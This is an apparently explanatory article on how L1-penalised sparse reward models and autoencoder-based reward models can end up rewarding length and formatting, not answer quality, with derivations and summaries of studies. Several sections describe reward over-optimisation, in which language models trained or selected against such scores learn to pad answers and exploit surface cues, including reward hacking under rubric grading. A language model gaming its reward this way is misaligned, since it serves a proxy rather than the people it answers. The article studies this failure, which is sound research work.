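# How sparse reward models come to reward surface features instead of quality

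## What a sparse reward model is and how it can go wrong

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit the function so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. The score can also be used without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the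 top one.

A sparse reward model scores answers using only a few of the candidate features and gives the rest zero weight. (In reinforcement learning, "sparse reward" usually refers instead to a reward that arrives rarely, such as only at the end of a game.) Sparsity is useful partly because a person can read a short list of features. It also has a statistical benefit. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) explains that an answer may have thousands of measurable attributes while a person's choice depends on only a handful, and that a fit that exploits this needs fewer comparisons. But the short list may include length and bold type and leave out correctness.

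### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to every score, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change them. A score of 7.2 therefore means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream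 behaviour, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) stresses that real comparisons may not fit it. For example, if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

Now let the score be linear, $r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of weights. The features might be a word count, the number of bulleted lines and a fact-checker's verdict. The score gap becomes

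$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=w^\top\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)=w^\top d,$$

and the vector $d$, the features of one answer minus those of the other, is the pair difference. The probability of preferring $y_1$ is then $\sigma(w^\top d)$, which is logistic regression with $d$ as the input and no intercept. Taking $d_i$ as chosen minus rejected in the $i$-th of $n$ pairs, the fit minimises

$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top d_i}\big).$$

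Anything the two answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out of $d$ and cannot receive a weight. For the same reason, only correlations between pair differences affect the fit. Hard questions may call for answers that are both longer and more detailed, but that pattern across prompts has no effect unless it also appears between two answers to the same prompt.

Large neural reward models are more like this than they appear. In the usual design, as Lambert explains, a small linear layer turns the language model's final hidden state into the score. If the rest of the network is frozen, training that layer is exactly the regression above, with thousands of unnamed features.

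### The L1 penalty and soft thresholding

Sparsity comes from an added cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\min_w\; L(w)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

Replacing $L$ with squared error gives the Lasso of ordinary regression. The number $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty on the weights. Analysts normally scale the features to equal variance first, since otherwise the penalty would be smaller for using length in characters than for using length in words.

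The case of a single feature and squared error shows why weights land on zero and don't merely get small. Let $b_0$ be the best weight without a penalty, and choose $b$ to minimise $\tfrac12(b-b_0)^2+\lambda|b|$. The solution, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives as the soft-thresholding lemma, is to move $b_0$ toward zero by $\lambda$ and to stop at zero if it would cross:

$$b=\operatorname{sign}(b_0)\,\max(|b_0|-\lambda,\,0).$$

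With $\lambda=0.3$, a feature with $b_0=0.9$ keeps a weight of 0.6, while a feature with $b_0=0.2$ gets zero. For the second feature, the loss including the penalty is 0.02 at a weight of zero, 0.035 at 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.2. The first small step away from zero improves the fit at a rate of 0.2 per unit of weight but increases the penalty by 0.3 per unit. Under a squared penalty (ridge regression), with $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$ in place of $\lambda|b|$, the same feature would end at $0.2/1.3\approx0.15$, because the penalty's slope shrinks with the weight. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes the difference in terms of force, with ridge pushing on a weight in proportion to its size and the L1 penalty pushing equally hard on every non-zero weight.

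*Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) notes that the Lasso applies this threshold to each feature separately when the features are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the paper's algorithm cycles through them and applies the threshold to each one's fit to the partial residual, which is what the other features leave unexplained. Whether a feature gets a nonzero weight therefore depends on which others already have one. If length already explains most of what completeness could explain, completeness may fall below the threshold.

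The logistic loss has no such closed formula, but a weight still stays at zero as long as the slope of $L$ in its direction is no steeper than $\lambda$. When all weights are zero, that slope is, up to sign, half the average chosen-minus-rejected difference in the feature. So as $\lambda$ decreases from a high value, the first feature to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest average gap on the common scale, whatever the reason for the gap.

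Yao and colleagues tried the penalty on a real reward model. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model whose final hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, and trained only the last layer. With 800 comparisons from a public preference dataset, roughly 92 coordinates (about 4.5%) kept a weight. With 3,200 comparisons, roughly 154 (7.5%) did. Test accuracy was at least 3% better than without the penalty, and they conclude that the penalty selects "a small and informative subset of features". These features are informative about preferences, but the coordinates are unlabeled, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the 154 track length.

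### Length as a stand-in for completeness

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. One answer recommends boiling vinegar and water, waiting an hour and pouring it out. A second gives the same steps, then adds rinsing the kettle and boiling plain water in it before making tea. People prefer the second answer because it is more complete, but it is also longer.

Completeness here is a quality attribute, a property that the reward should track. Length is a surface feature, because extra words should not raise the score when completeness, correctness and other quality attributes are held fixed. Length will still predict preferences over thousands of such pairs, because the longer answer is usually the more complete one. A feature that predicts preferences through this kind of correlation is a proxy. Length is therefore a proxy because of how it predicts preferences, but classing it as a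 surface feature is a decision about what the reward should depend on. A surface feature need not be a proxy. For example, the share of semicolons in an answer is a surface feature but probably not a proxy for anything.

Some annotators may simply like long answers, complete or not. Length then affects the labels directly, and a model that gives it weight predicts those labels correctly. The fault is in the labels, which don't match what the designer wanted. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) formally assume that preferences stay the same when a "spurious" feature changes and the quality features do not. Yet they also allow that annotators may favour length at equal quality, and they call such a feature spurious because it should not determine the system's behaviour later.

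In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define spurious features without referring to causes. A feature is spurious if, given the prompt and all the other listed features, its value makes no difference to the expected true reward. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which others are listed. If completeness is left off the list, length carries information about the true reward and so counts as relevant. They acknowledge that length can be classified this way.

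Moya and colleagues prove, for linear scores and small score gaps, that even with unlimited data a spurious feature "generically" receives non-zero weight if its average differs between chosen and rejected answers, or if it correlates with the quality features. The important exception is when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and every quality attribute is among the features. The contributions from the difference in averages and from the correlation then cancel, and an unpenalised fit to unlimited data puts zero weight on length, however closely length follows completeness. The correlation therefore gives length a weight only when another condition fails. A quality attribute may be missing or badly measured, people's choices may not follow the logistic curve, or there may be too few comparisons. The penalty itself may also be the cause, because it shrinks the weights on quality attributes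 and can leave part of their joint effect for length to absorb.

### Predicting, estimating and selecting

Someone fitting a sparse reward model might want it to predict preferences, estimate the true weights, or select the right features. These goals are easy to confuse because a single fit produces the predictions, the weight estimates, and the selected features. For the Lasso in linear regression, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) measures failure at each goal differently. For prediction, it uses the mean squared error of the fitted values, and for estimation, the squared distance between the fitted and true weights. For selection, it uses a yes-or-no check of whether the fitted weights have the same zeros and signs as the true ones.

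Even with unlimited data, a sparse reward model can estimate its weights accurately and still select the wrong features. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) defines estimation as consistent if the error in the weights tends to zero, and selection as consistent only if the probability of recovering exactly the right set of features tends to one. If length doesn't belong in that set but its weight only shrinks toward zero as the data grow, without ever reaching it, the model selects the wrong features at every sample size even though its estimate of that weight is consistent.

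A sparse reward model can predict preferences almost as well as the true model while selecting only the wrong feature. Suppose completeness alone drives preferences, with a true weight of 1, and a rival model puts weight 1 on length and none on completeness. Suppose also that the differences in completeness and length between paired responses each have variance 1 and are jointly normal with correlation 0.95. The mean squared gap between the two models' score differences is then $2(1-0.95)=0.1$, against a variance of 1 for the true score difference. The models rank the responses differently in about 10% of pairs, mostly those in which completeness hardly differs and people's own choices are close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true weights predict about 67.5% of choices, and the length-only model predicts about 66.5%.

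General theory supports this. *Assumptionless consistency of the Lasso* (2013) proves that the Lasso's predictions become as good as those of the true weights if the analyst sets the limit on total weight correctly and the number of observations is much larger than the logarithm of the number of features. Hesterberg and colleagues observe in their review that good prediction requires no strict conditions on how the features correlate. Consistent selection requires that the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features not be too large, which is known as the irrepresentable condition. They also warn that the penalty that predicts best tends to be too small for selection. A penalty large enough to remove every irrelevant feature also shrinks the relevant weights so far that predictions get worse. A penalty tuned for prediction therefore leaves some irrelevant features with small weights,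 which is usually acceptable if prediction is the goal.

All of this concerns linear regression. For sparse reward models, Yao and colleagues bound the error in the score differences. Under a further condition on the correlations, they also bound the distance between the fitted and true weights. Neither bound guarantees that the model has selected the right features.

### Why selection matters once answers compete for the score

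If the length-only model just had to rank pairs like those in its training data, losing one percentage point would matter little. But optimisation changes which answers it has to score. Best-of-N with that model returns the longest of N drafts, which may be longest because it includes the missing rinse or because it spends three paragraphs on the history of limescale. Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the language model itself to produce whatever scores well. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimisation, from overfitting. In over-optimisation, the language model does get better at the objective it was given, but that objective is the wrong one.

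Moya and colleagues show that a model can score well on new comparisons while relying partly on features that only correlate with quality. They trained a language model on synthetic hotel choices in which price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes were just correlated with the better choice. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind was 92%, but it fell to 74% when they suppressed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. More data from the same source probably would not help much, because in their linear analysis it reduces the estimation error but does not change the weight on spurious features. These results suggest a risk for sparse reward models but do not measure it, because they trained a dense model with Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward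 model. They also changed the correlation by hand and did not optimise answers against a score.

In one respect, a sparse model can fail worse than a dense one. A dense model that relies on length will usually still give completeness some credit, but an L1 fit can set the weight on completeness to exactly zero. The rinse and the second boil then raise an answer's score only by making it longer. The main questions are when the penalty keeps length or formatting but drops the quality that made them predictive, whether someone building or judging the model can predict this from the preference data, and which remedies still work once a system selects answers by their scores. Since most of the theory comes from general statistics and most of the experiments from dense neural reward models, much of the answer also depends on what researchers have shown directly for sparse reward models.

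## Choosing the features the model may use

An L1 penalty can only keep or drop features that the developer put on the list. If completeness is a single feature, the fit can weigh it directly against length. If it is spread over many features, each may fall below the penalty's threshold and be dropped. If it is missing, length may be the best stand-in available. Developers take candidate features from three main places: attributes that people define by hand, the coordinates of a language model's last hidden layer, and features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a hidden layer.

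### Attributes defined by hand

The simplest method is to write down properties of an answer and measure each one. Some models combine these measurements with a neural network's encoding of the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to both text and structured features. Other developers ask people to rate answers for helpfulness, safety or verbosity, train a layer to predict those ratings, and use a weighted sum of the predictions as the reward. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that the ratings are expensive and vary between annotators. They also point out that each predicted rating is still opaque, since a helpfulness score, for instance, doesn't show what made the answer helpful.

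A hand-made list includes a quality attribute only if someone thought of it and found a way to measure it. This favours surface features, because a program can count words and bullet points exactly and with almost no computation, while judging completeness takes a careful reader, or a model imitating one, for every answer. A list limited to easily measured features will therefore tend to contain all of the formatting and only some of the quality. But the features have names, so anyone who reads the selected set can see that it contains word count and lacks completeness. Broad ratings such as "helpfulness" are harder to judge, because they partly measure length if the raters favour long answers.

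### Coordinates of the last hidden layer

A language model's final hidden state has many coordinates (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B). Using them as features requires no annotation beyond the preferences, and they probably carry some information about most properties of the answer, including its quality. But the model's training doesn't force each coordinate to represent a single property.

This matters for an L1 penalty in a way that it doesn't for ridge regression. Suppose completeness is an even blend of 100 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so that

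$$\text{completeness}=\tfrac{1}{10}(z_1+z_2+\dots+z_{100}).$$

A weight of 1 on completeness then amounts to a weight of 0.1 on each coordinate. With squared error and the penalty of 0.3 used earlier, soft thresholding sets all hundred of these weights to zero. If length has a coordinate to itself and an unpenalised weight of only 0.4, it keeps a weight of 0.1. The model then rewards only length, although the features included completeness and completeness mattered more. Ridge regression would divide every weight by 1.3, leaving completeness well ahead. These numbers are invented. Yao and colleagues fitted an L1 penalty to these coordinates but did not examine whether real models spread quality across more coordinates than length.

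### The theory of sparse preference learning

The theory that Yao and colleagues developed applies directly to sparse reward models, so its exact terms are worth having. It starts from what they call a sparse random utility model. Write $d$ for the number of candidate features, keeping $d_i$ for the $i$-th pair difference. The true weights $w^*$ have at most $k$ non-zero entries, and the probability of preferring one answer to another is $F(w^{*\top}d_i/\sigma)$, where $F$ is a symmetric curve rising from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ sets how random people's choices are. A logistic $F$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. A normal curve gives an older alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The error of an estimate $\hat w$ is the mean squared gap between estimated and true score differences,

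$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat w-w^*)^\top d_i\big)^2 .$$

Without sparsity, the best error any method can guarantee scales as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Yao and colleagues prove that it falls to $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ when at most $k$ features are relevant. For 2,048 features, 100 of them relevant, and 3,200 comparisons, the first expression is 0.64 and the second about 0.09. Both leave out constants, so they show how the error scales, not how large it is. But the method that reaches this rate has to try every possible set of $k$ features, and there are already about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100.

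The L1 penalty avoids this search, and they prove two guarantees for it. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$, however the features correlate. The faster rate of $(k/n)\log d$, which is close to the best possible, needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $d_id_i^\top$ over the pairs. The condition is that

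$$v^\top\Sigma v\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|v\|_2^2$$

for every vector $v$ that is concentrated on few features, meaning that for some set of at most $k$ features, the absolute entries outside the set add up to no more than three times those inside. Here $v$ stands for a possible error in the weights, and $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared change it would make to the score differences. The condition therefore rules out large errors in a few weights that would hardly affect any comparison in the data.

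Replacing completeness with length is an error of this kind. Moving one unit of weight from completeness to length gives $v=(-1,1)$. If both pair differences have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the left side is $2(1-\rho)$ and the right side is 1, so the condition fails when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At the correlation of 0.95 in the earlier example, the left side is 0.1. A constant smaller than ½ would still give a bound, but a looser one. The slower guarantee holds at any correlation, but it only limits the error in score differences, which this swap hardly changes.

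Extending either guarantee to the selected set would take something like the irrepresentable condition, which Yao and colleagues neither assume nor check.

### What the experiments tested

Their simulations have the same gap. They used 100 features, gave nonzero weight to $k$ of them chosen at random, and drew every feature of every answer independently from a uniform distribution. The L1 fit had a lower estimation error than the unpenalised one, most clearly when few features mattered or comparisons were scarce. But because the draws were independent, an irrelevant feature could be a proxy for a relevant one only by chance in a small sample. The simulations therefore did not test a correlated proxy like length, and the error they report would not show which features the fit had kept.

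The experiments on real preferences measured accuracy. The results for the frozen Llama-3.2-1B described earlier (a gain of at least 3 points, with about 4.5% to 7.5% of weights kept) come from rm-static, a dataset of machine-written answers. On SHP, which has human-written answers, the shares of weights kept were nearly the same, at 4.2% and 7.2%. The benefit was smaller when training covered the whole network and the penalty applied only to the last layer. Accuracy on rm-static then rose by 0.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B, from 66.8% to 67.7%, and by 1.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter version. These comparisons use the best of 13 penalty strengths, which somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit. Full training also changes what the penalty does, because the network can rearrange its features or make them larger so that smaller weights suffice.

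The 4.5% and 7.5% figures depend on the penalty and the coordinates, so they don't establish what share of features matters to people. Yao and colleagues set the frozen model's penalty to $0.5/\sqrt n$, so it halved when the number of comparisons quadrupled, and a weaker penalty lets the model use more features. Even a reward that follows a single direction in the hidden space could need a nonzero weight on every coordinate.

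Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, cite these shares as evidence that real rewards are sparse, and ask when sparsity makes a separate reward model worth fitting. The alternative is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which represents the reward implicitly through the language model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability for an early token must reflect how good the likely continuations are. This mixes the reward with the original model's probabilities and turns sparse weights into dense ones. For a constructed task with two-token answers, they prove that a reward model can reach an error of order $(k/n)\log d$, while DPO cannot get below order $d/n$ once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more. The proof assumes the second token's weights are known and doesn't extend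 to three tokens. It also doesn't establish an advantage for the L1 penalty, because the rate they give for that method, $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$, is no smaller than $d/n$ when $n$ is that large. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences from fewer examples than DPO, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of sparsity.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

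A sparse autoencoder tries to replace unnamed coordinates with features that a person can name. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of activations $f_1,\dots,f_M$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i\,v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most activations at zero, either through an L1 cost on the activations or by keeping only the $K$ largest (the "TopK" version). The hope is that each direction comes to stand for one concept. To find out which, researchers collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common.

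If the reward is linear in the hidden state, with weights $w$, it splits into

$$w^\top h=w^\top b+\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top v_i)+w^\top(h-\hat h).$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses $w^\top v_i$ to rank features by their effect on the reward. According to its documentation, reconstruction is never exact, so even the full set of features leaves a small part of the reward's variance unexplained. The candidate features lack any information about quality contained in that part.

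An aspect of quality, such as completeness, can also be split across several features. The autoencoder's training objective doesn't include preferences, so the autoencoder learns a single feature for completeness only if that helps it reconstruct hidden states. It might instead learn one feature for complete recipes and another for complete proofs, or several near-duplicates that split the weight completeness would otherwise have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people want.

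Their own system, SARM, puts an autoencoder inside a reward model. They trained a TopK autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the final token of each of 50 million sequences of web text. They then removed the later layers, froze the encoder, and trained the earlier layers together with a linear reward on its features, using about 80,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones, the version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6, while the best competing model in their comparison, with 27 billion, scored 72.5. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretraining contributes something. On factual accuracy, however, SARM scored 68.5, below several rivals, including GPT-4.1 at 82.9.

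It is hard to tell from the published features what SARM rewards. One feature with a positive weight was labelled "ethical considerations" by GPT-4o, but one of the passages shown for it is an offer to answer any other questions. Another positive feature, labelled as calculations and programming, is active on sentences that announce a boxed final answer. A few passages aren't enough to tell whether these features track ethics and mathematics or the way polite and mathematical answers tend to end. But SARM uses only the hidden state of the final token, where information about the ending is likely to be strong. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety feature, scores shifted for preferred answers to safety questions but hardly at all for other answers. The feature is therefore selective, but a feature for the stock phrases of a refusal could produce the same result. A better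 test would be to rewrite the ending while keeping the content fixed.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from autoencoders that others have already trained. For each feature, the method takes how often it is active on preferred answers and subtracts how often it is active on rejected ones. It keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative differences. The reward model then measures how far an answer's hidden state points along each of these 256 features' directions and passes the results to a small neural network, which returns the score.

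This selection rule evaluates each feature separately and, unlike an L1 fit, doesn't adjust for what the other features already explain. A feature that tracks length can therefore be selected whenever preferred answers are longer, even if they are preferred only for being more complete. The small network can reduce the feature's influence afterwards, but nothing pushes its weight to zero.

Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on 1,000 labelled examples with 0.13 million adjustable parameters, against 39 to 108 million for the reward models they compared it with. Its accuracy is high, but this reveals little about the chosen features, because random directions scored nearly as well. With Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model, the selected directions gave 94.4% accuracy on a safety dataset and 93.6% on a truthfulness dataset, while random directions gave 93.0% and 90.7%. The full hidden state gave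 94.7% and 93.6%. Almost any reasonable choice of inputs evidently preserves most of the information needed to predict these preferences.

Liu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from using the reward models to filter a language model's own answers for further training. Filtering with SparseRM led to a score of 79.9% on the safety test, compared with 78.7% when the reward model used the full hidden state. They attribute the difference to features that generalise better to new text. The advantage on their other tests was 0.9 points or less. Filtering is also a milder test of a reward model than training a language model to maximise its score.

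### Sparse activations and sparse weights

"Sparse" means different things in these systems. In SARM, the activations are sparse, so only a few features are non-zero for any one answer. In the models of Yao and colleagues, the reward weights are sparse, so the same short list of features applies to every answer. SparseRM also uses a short list, but the list is chosen before the reward is fitted.

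| System | Candidate features | Non-zero for one answer | Features that can affect the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 hidden coordinates | Nearly all | About 92 to 154, kept by an L1 penalty |
| SARM, Llama-3.2-3B | 49,152 autoencoder features | 144 | Potentially all, since the weights carry no penalty |
| SparseRM | 256 directions, chosen in advance | Nearly all | 256, through a small network |

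Sparse activations make a single score easy to explain, because a developer can list the 144 or fewer terms that produced it, but the whole reward function is still too long to read. A language model trained against SARM could raise its score through any of tens of thousands of features, including ones that rarely appeared in the preference data. The statistical theory of what an L1 penalty keeps also doesn't apply to SARM's reward, since its training never forces a choice between length and completeness. An L1 penalty on SARM's reward weights would make the weights sparse as well as the activations, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses autoencoder features related to formatting in existing reward models, which removes surface features but doesn't choose a short list of features to use.

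### Features for "good reasoning" that tracked the form of the answer

A feature that is easy to interpret can still be mislabeled. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features that represent good reasoning, then checked what they had found. They took solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and kept 1,000 "good" solutions with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 "bad" ones with a reward of at most 0.5. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for these solutions.

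The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. For good and bad solutions, the score was 0.005 using all features and 0.79 using only the features that individually separated good from bad, projected into a low-dimensional map. But those features were chosen using the same solutions on which the separation was then measured, which would have raised the score in any case.

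The good solutions also differed in form. Their median length was 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only length and these two markers reached an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that a random good solution scores higher than a random bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is largely "solution completeness", meaning that the solution reaches a well-formed end. (In the kettle example, completeness meant including the steps that the user needs.) Finishing has some value, but a solution can be complete in this sense and still have the wrong answer.

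Their results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The AUC of 0.70 has a spread of ±0.20 across folds, and length alone reached only 0.60. The word-based classifier did almost as well after they removed digits and the words that mark a final answer, so the solutions also differed in their other words. Some of that difference may reflect better reasoning. The study does show that simple text cues can separate the groups without an autoencoder, so a feature's ability to separate them is not enough reason to call it "reasoning".

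A ready-made autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text without rewards, had no feature that came close to separating good solutions from bad. Its best feature had a silhouette score of 0.059, below the cutoff of 0.1. A developer who takes candidates from such a dictionary may therefore find no single feature for a good solution. SARM relies on a weighted combination of features, which could still predict quality, but an L1 penalty discourages combinations of many weak features.

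## Measuring how surface features go together with quality

The features an L1 fit keeps from a given list of candidates depend on how much each feature differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, and on how the features' pair differences correlate with one another. A developer can measure both before fitting a model. Once a reward model exists, a developer can also test whether it responds to a surface feature itself by rewriting answers to change only that feature and measuring the change in reward. Almost all the published numbers come from dense neural reward models or the data behind them. They show which correlations are likely in a sparse estimator's data, but not which features it would select.

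### How often people choose the longer answer

The easiest statistic to compute is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. Length was the first surface feature to get much attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that length predicted the labels in preference datasets, and that training a language model on a reward for length alone reproduced much of the improvement from RLHF. These results are now dated, since they concern datasets and models from 2023 or earlier.

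Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the comparison to formatting. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gaps were wider in AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, where preferred answers averaged 325 words against 239 and 42.8% used bold type against 16.8%. They were narrower in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 had to score specific qualities there, such as honesty and truthfulness, before the scores were averaged into a preference.

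For a yes-or-no feature such as containing a list, the penalty responds to two numbers. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature, and $p$ the share of those pairs in which people chose that answer. The average chosen-minus-rejected difference is $q(2p-1)$. Dividing by the root mean square of the difference, $\sqrt q$, puts the feature on a common scale and gives

$$\sqrt q\,(2p-1).$$

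*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports $p$ for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train several strong open reward models. When only one answer had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. With $p=0.655$, the scaled gap is about 0.22 if half of all pairs differ in structure, but 0.04 if 2% do. A developer who records only how often annotators choose the list-like answer can't distinguish these cases, although in the first case the feature would enter the model at a penalty five times as high.

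These counts don't show why people chose the answer with the list, which may also have been more complete. Written explanations are of limited help. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset in which annotators justify their choices, 31.2% of the justifications contain a word associated with verbosity and 49.4% a word associated with correctness. The verbosity list, however, includes "detailed" and "thorough", and the correctness list includes "complete" and "informative". Someone who calls the longer kettle answer "more thorough" is probably praising the extra rinse, but this counts as a remark about length.

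### Correlations between pair differences

To see whether length could replace completeness, a developer needs the correlation between the two in the pair differences. With $d_{ij}$ for feature $j$ in pair $i$, the natural version is

$$R_{jk}=\frac{\sum_i d_{ij}\,d_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_{ij}^2\;\sum_i d_{ik}^2}} .$$

Unlike an ordinary correlation, $R$ doesn't subtract the means. Swapping the two answers in a pair flips the sign of both differences but doesn't change their product, so $R$ is the same whichever answer comes first. Subtracting the means would make the result depend on that order. The fit also has no intercept, so it uses the same uncentered products.

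When length and completeness are strongly correlated, one could stand in for the other. Small correlations with individual quality attributes don't rule out a strong overall relationship, because the attributes together may predict length well. For example, if length has a correlation of 0.5 with each of three uncorrelated quality attributes, they jointly explain 75% of its variance. The correlation matrix also includes only measured attributes, and random error in the ratings pulls its entries toward zero.

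Studies more often report correlations across a whole collection of answers, but these mix differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives such correlations for 21,362 answers that people rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.94 for correctness, 0.50 for coherence and only 0.08 for length in characters, down from 0.20 for length in the dataset's predecessor.

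Their table doesn't give the correlation between length and correctness, but the other figures limit it. If $r_{LH}$ is the correlation of length with helpfulness and $r_{CH}$ that of correctness with helpfulness, the missing correlation must lie within

$$r_{LH}\,r_{CH}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{LH}^2)(1-r_{CH}^2)},$$

which here runs from about −0.25 to 0.41. So length cannot have been a close substitute for rated correctness in these data, at least across answers. For coherence, the same formula allows anything from −0.82 to 0.91, which is hardly a limit at all. Pair differences could behave differently from either. The dataset is public and has two rated answers to each of 10,681 prompts, so anyone can compute the full matrix $R$ from it.

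*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to comparing length with several separately rated attributes among answers to the same prompt. It reanalyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers by 21 language models. Each person scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100, then rated the top one on seven attributes, including factuality, fluency and helpfulness. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, with the other text features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen held fixed. The next strongest feature, similarity to the prompt, was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, and lists and headings with an increase of 1.93.

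People also rated longer answers higher on factuality and on covering several viewpoints. For each standard deviation by which the top answer exceeded its rivals in length, its ratings on both were 0.09 standard deviations higher. Using the answer's own length instead of the difference, the figures were 0.16 for factuality and 0.15 for viewpoints. The density of numbers and capitalised words, a measure intended to capture factual content, had an association of 0.01 with perceived factuality.

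These coefficients are small, but they can't go directly into the matrix $R$. They were estimated with eleven other text features held fixed, and people rated the attributes only for the answer they liked best, so the quality differences between answers are missing. They also don't establish that longer answers were more factual, because people who are impressed by a long answer may rate it as more factual without checking.

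How closely length follows quality also depends on the kind of quality measured. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one, to grade answers to 500 prompts at eight points during a language model's training. Length correlated strongly with satisfying criteria that require something to be present, but had essentially no relationship with satisfying criteria that require a fault to be absent. Some of the first correlation may come from the training itself, during which answers nearly tripled in length. But each added sentence is also another chance to include a required item, while it does nothing to remove an error.

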